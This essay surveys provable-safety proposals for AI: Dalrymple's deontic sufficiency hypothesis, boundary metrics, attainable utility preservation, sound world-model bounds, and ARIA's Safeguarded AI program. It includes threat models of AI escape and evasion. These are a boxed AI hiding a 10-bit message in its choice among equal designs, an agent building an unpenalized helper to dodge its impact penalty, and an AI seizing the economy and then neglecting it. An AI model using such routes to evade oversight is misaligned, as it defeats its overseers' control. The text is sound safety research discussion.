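Dalrymple calls his claim the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means concerned with what is permitted or forbidden). He set it out in 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. A trajectory τ is a sequence of states and actions in a mathematical model of the world. The hypothesis is that there are features f₁, …, fₖ for which all of the following hold:

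- People can understand the features, and each one gives every finite trajectory a value in (−∞, 0].
- If every fᵢ(τ) is near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable.
- Technologies within the reach of science could, with high probability, bring every feature to 0.

Because the trajectories are finite, a proof or a monitor can determine whether one of them broke a limit, but harm that occurs after a trajectory ends doesn't count. If the trajectory covers ten years, solvent that reaches a well in the eleventh year leaves every feature at 0.

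The ceiling at zero means an AI system can't offset violations by doing good. Suppose one feature is minus the number of people the system kills. A system that cured a disease and killed three people would score −3, the same as a system that killed three people and cured nothing.

The second clause requires that the world be safe whenever the features are near 0. A safe world may still have features far from 0, just as a loud concert may leave everyone's hearing intact. The clause requires only that some region close to 0 be safe, without specifying where danger begins, so it is a much weaker requirement than a known failure threshold.

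Feasibility rules out limits that nobody could meet. A feature that counted every human death would be strict enough, but no technology could bring the count to 0. Dalrymple adds in a footnote that for an initial period, while the AI system builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions would count. If 100 people would have died in some region anyway and 103 die after the system acts, it scores −3 rather than −103. This scoring requires an estimate of what would have happened without the system, which no instrument records.

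The plan also depends on other hypotheses, including that people can build a world model accurate enough for the features to be meaningful. Kolly and Segerie describe building one as potentially one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history, although Dalrymple thought it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

### Boundaries around people

Dalrymple was optimistic about the hypothesis largely because of work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, such as the membrane of a cell or the skin of a person. The mathematical tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. If I is the state of the inside, E the state of the outside and B the state of the blanket, then

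P(I | B, E) = P(I | B).

Someone who knows B learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. For example, if a sealed room gains heat only through its walls, someone who knows the temperature of the walls learns nothing more about the air inside by checking the weather.

Critch measures a violation by how far this equation fails from one moment to the next. This quantity, the leak, is the mutual information between the outside now and the inside a moment later, given the present state of the inside and the boundary. The negative of the leak is a feature of the kind the hypothesis requires, since it is 0 when the boundary is intact and negative otherwise. For example, if an unseen coin toss decides whether a virus enters someone's cells, and nothing at the boundary indicates the result beforehand, the leak is 1 bit and the feature is −1.

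In 2022 Dalrymple sketched a protective AI that would score the world by its worst-off citizen, taking the minimum over everyone's boundary violations and shortfalls in basic resources. If one person in a million scores −5 and the others 0, the average is −0.000005 but the minimum is −5. The minimum therefore reflects serious harm to a few people, which barely changes the rates of user distress that developers publish.

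Limits of this kind would cover violence and pandemics. According to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple accepts that they would probably not cover cancer, because a tumor grows inside the person's blanket and an AI system would have to cross that blanket to intervene.

Critics have raised harder cases. A surgeon crosses a patient's boundary to save her life. Without entering anyone's body, an AI system could take over the whole economy, wait until people had forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining the machines that feed them. Defenders reply that the patient consented and that the AI system broke a promise. These are reasonable answers, but identifying consent and promises requires interpreting meaning, which the boundaries were supposed to make unnecessary. Speech raises the same problem, because a lie and a truthful warning both reach a person through the ears, which any workable boundary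 has to leave open.

### Limiting an agent's impact

Another approach limits how much an AI system changes its own power to act. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020). The designers give the agent a task and a set of auxiliary goals that it doesn't pursue. Let Vᵢ(s, a) be how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

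R(s, a) − (λ / Z) × Σ |Vᵢ(s, a) − Vᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the reward for the task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is the sum of the Vᵢ(s, ∅), which keeps the penalty on a sensible scale.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room. The short route pushes a box into a corner from which it can't be recovered, and the long route goes around it. With λ = 5, the figures might be:

| | Do nothing | Short route | Long route |
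|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the task | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Ability to move the box to the window | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Ability to reach the charger | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Penalty | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 8.5 |

The robot takes the long route, although nobody specified that the box mattered. In Turner and colleagues' small simulated worlds, the method worked even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. This is good evidence that a limit can prevent damage without a description of what people value. Because the formula uses absolute values, it penalizes gains in power as well as losses. In one test, an agent left its off-switch alone because disabling it would have let the agent achieve much more than doing nothing would, and the formula penalized that gain.

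The method has known failures. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that an agent could build a helper that isn't subject to the penalty and then restrict itself, so that its own abilities hardly seem to change. The penalty also discourages side effects without ruling them out. If the short route were worth 20 points instead of 10, the robot would take it despite the 4-point penalty and ruin the box. And the formula measures changes in what the agent can do, not harm to people. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of paracetamol can do just as much afterward as before, so its penalty is about zero.

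### Bounds in place of predictions

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as head of a British research program on these ideas, defends them against the objection that nobody can specify safety. In her view, engineers can specify which states are off limits in a particular setting, and separately what the system should achieve, without having to write down human preferences.

A model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen to be useful in a safety proof. It is sound if everything it implies is true, and a sound model can leave many details unspecified. Suppose a large battery is at 30°C, must not exceed 50°C, and never warms by more than 4°C an hour, whatever the load and the weather. After four hours it can't be hotter than 46°C, so engineers can prove it will stay within the limit for that long without forecasting its actual temperature. After six hours the bound is 54°C, so they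 can no longer prove this, even if the battery would have reached only 35°C.

Ammann proposes dealing with widening bounds by verifying a system for short periods. Engineers can also prove that a simple backup controller could still recover the system, which is easier than proving the system safe. The main controller can then be as complicated as they like, as long as the backup takes over before recovery becomes impossible.

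Andrew Dickson has made the most detailed case against the approach. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers used formal methods to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software to fail. But software accounts for only about 20 percent of the historical risk of failure on Mars missions, and the proof didn't cover the other 80 percent.

Dickson thinks the threats people most want to prevent are too complex to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be missing too. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at that rate would need 1.4 million petabytes. For misinformation, a developer wouldn't know whose mind to model, because the reader of an answer can post it anywhere.

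Much of this criticism is aimed at exact prediction, which Ammann doesn't attempt. To show that a virus can't infect people, she would check whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, looking only at a tiny patch of the cell's surface. If none could, there would be no need to simulate a body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which is expected of a conservative limit. But Dickson also points out that a DNA sequence can do harm by other routes, for instance if someone edits it directly into a person's cells. A sound limit on one route doesn't protect against another, which is the same coverage problem as in Loy-Lange.

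Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, makes a similar complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. If the system's outputs are checked against a world model instead, he argues, someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. Ammann largely agrees about the parameters but replies that the proofs are about the formal model of the world, not the network. She adds that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down where others can inspect them.

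Hatfield-Dodds's further objection is harder to answer. He says advocates cite well-understood, closed settings to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is important. Another critic pressed the point by asking how anyone would construct a sound bound on human psychology, since Ammann had said the approach was meant for AI systems capable of exploiting it.

The bound "the reader may do anything" is sound but useless, because a verifier that assumed it would have to block every message. A useful bound would have to rule out some reactions for every possible reader. The persuasion experiments give no basis for that, since the best AI model that Shen and colleagues tested could barely predict how far one conversation would move someone's beliefs.

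Dalrymple's answer is to keep such a system from talking to people. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he describes a superintelligent AI inside a sealed computer that receives only problems with a single correct answer. To design a face mask, it would have to meet requirements for cost, weight and efficiency, followed by perhaps 50 tiebreakers, and prove that only one design was best. If 1,024 designs were equally good, its choice among them could carry a hidden 10-bit message. With one permitted design, it can only answer or decline, which conveys at most 1 bit.

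This is a real solution, but it gives up most of what people use AI for. Dalrymple estimates that tasks of this kind generate 5 to 12 percent of GDP. Ammann thinks her approach suits power grids and supply chains but is a poor fit for chatbots. She also considers it a poor fit for any problem that depends on what individual people do, unless their actions average out like the motions of molecules in a gas. Advocates and critics therefore disagree less about chatbots than the argument suggests.

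### Designing things so that proofs are possible

Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark wrote one of the papers Dickson criticizes. Omohundro accepts many of Dickson's specific points but not his conclusion. He replies that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with a proof in mind. An untrusted AI system could propose an action and supply a proof that the action obeys the rules, and a small, trusted program could check the proof with little computation.

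He also argues that a proof doesn't need a simulation. Take a weight of mass m on a frictionless spring of stiffness k, with position x and velocity v. Its energy,

E = ½mv² + ½kx²,

never changes, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With 1 joule of energy and a stiffness of 200 newtons per meter, the weight stays within 10 centimeters of its resting point forever, and nobody has to calculate where it will be tomorrow. A commenter objected that complex minds built from neural networks probably have no such neat law. Omohundro conceded that their behavior is hard to predict in detail, but said that engineers can still put constraints on them and prove that they stay within those.

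A safety proof works best when the harm is a violation of the system's own rules. One commenter described a program whose ordinary, permitted requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere. A proof that the program never harms anything would have to cover every other system on the internet to exclude this case, which makes it much harder than a proof that the program withstands attacks.

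### DNA, chips and software

The case for simple limits is strongest where a harm has to pass through a machine that people can control. For DNA synthesis, Omohundro proposes a machine that would make only sequences with a digital signature, a code that only an approved authority can produce but any machine can check. The machine wouldn't have to assess whether a sequence is dangerous. Tamper sensors would erase its keys if someone opened it.

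A list of forbidden pathogens is less restrictive but also weaker. A machine can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list, but a gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ by one letter and about 4.5 million that differ by two. The machine therefore has to block anything sufficiently similar to a listed sequence, and similarity is only a proxy for danger. Requiring signatures avoids this problem by blocking every sequence that nobody has approved. The approving committee still has to judge what is dangerous, but it can spend weeks on a sequence and refuse doubtful ones.

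The number of operations a chip performs is an even simpler quantity, and the chip can count it exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues mention AI hardware that works only in certain places or for a limited time, or that its overseers can slow down or switch off remotely. Suppose each license allows a chip 10²¹ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the license runs out after about 29 days, and a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs 100,000 licenses. Like Young's hardware bounds on speed, force and reach, this limit holds whatever the software does, but it applies equally to a model that designs vaccines and one that designs weapons.

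Both limits depend on the machine matching the one described in the proof. Dickson points out that a buyer can't easily confirm that a device has no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect, and that inspecting it closely enough to find out could create new security risks.

The evidence has changed most for software. In HACMS, a program run by the US military research agency DARPA, formally verified components such as the operating system kernel seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. But verifying seL4 alone had taken 20 person-years. Ammann expects AI to make such proofs take much less work. She notes that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, rose from 26 to 63 percent in one year. The machine-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how much they have improved since.

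Suppose a proof shows that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input of up to 100 bytes. There are more than 10²⁴⁰ such inputs, so no amount of testing could replace the proof. The property is also exact, because a program either reads memory it shouldn't or it doesn't, and people of every political view can agree on which.

At least for code, AI's progress in proving theorems weakens Dickson's prediction that AI would not help much in time. However, he expected AI to help more with proving theorems than with modeling the world, and ruling out memory errors takes very little modeling. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety. For example, the email program used by the bakery's agent could be free of memory errors and still deliver a message that a walnut cake contains no nuts.

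### What ARIA is funding

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded Dalrymple's ideas with £59 million. Its Safeguarded AI program, which began in 2024, aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a world model and a safety specification. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine research teams that were to develop quantitative guarantees for AI in safety-critical uses.

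The program has since narrowed its applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialized ones, and ARIA canceled that part of the program. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

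In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann also gives a political reason. Timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would try to make society more resilient instead. ARIA moved £18 million into tools that let many AI agents build and check proofs together. A specification in these tools might limit how much a system can raise the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. For instance, a grid controller might need a proof that it raises the yearly chance of a blackout by no more than 1 in 100,000.

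ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program is focusing on cybersecurity first. According to its page, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will finish. Ammann lists power grids, medical devices, clinical trials and climate models among possible later uses. The program ends in 2027.

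ARIA's choices fit the pattern in this dispute. It has started with systems whose states are exact and where an attacker is a serious threat, and most of the later uses it lists involve systems that engineers and scientists already model. The list does not include manipulation or emotional dependence. The larger plan is still untested. A later review posted with *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* criticized the plan because after two years nobody had produced even a toy version, such as a video game with a formal world model.

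### Weeks or decades

Even if the deontic sufficiency hypothesis is true, it covers only existential safety. Doctors could lose their skills, and chatbots could worsen thousands of people's delusions, while humanity remained in no danger of extinction. Dalrymple doesn't claim otherwise, and his plan was to remove the most urgent danger and give people time to deal with the rest. Gradual disempowerment is a harder case, because it might end in an existential catastrophe without crossing anyone's boundary along the way.

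Whether a few limits would be enough also depends on how long they have to last. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding limits that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until someone discovered a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, because the AI system would have great influence over the world throughout. Yet Dalrymple's 2022 post allowed for a system with an overall plan lasting "some number of decades".

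If new routes to harm keep appearing, a fixed set of limits becomes much less likely to be enough over time. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each week that the AI system, or someone using it, finds a dangerous route that the limits don't cover. The chance of getting through four weeks without one is 96 percent, but over ten years it is about 0.5 percent. Engineers who protect aircraft and reactors also face failures that their limits don't cover, but they can correct the limits after an accident, which would be impossible after human extinction.

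By 2026 Dalrymple had given up on the political half of the plan. He told The Cognitive Revolution that the plan had assumed every developer with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI safely, and that competition, especially with China, had made such an agreement unworkable. He now expects rogue AI systems and a larger number of well-behaved ones, which could use proofs to cooperate against the rogue ones. He still thinks people could contain a superintelligent AI for another 20 or 30 years, but only for narrow uses where they can reliably check the definition of a hazard.
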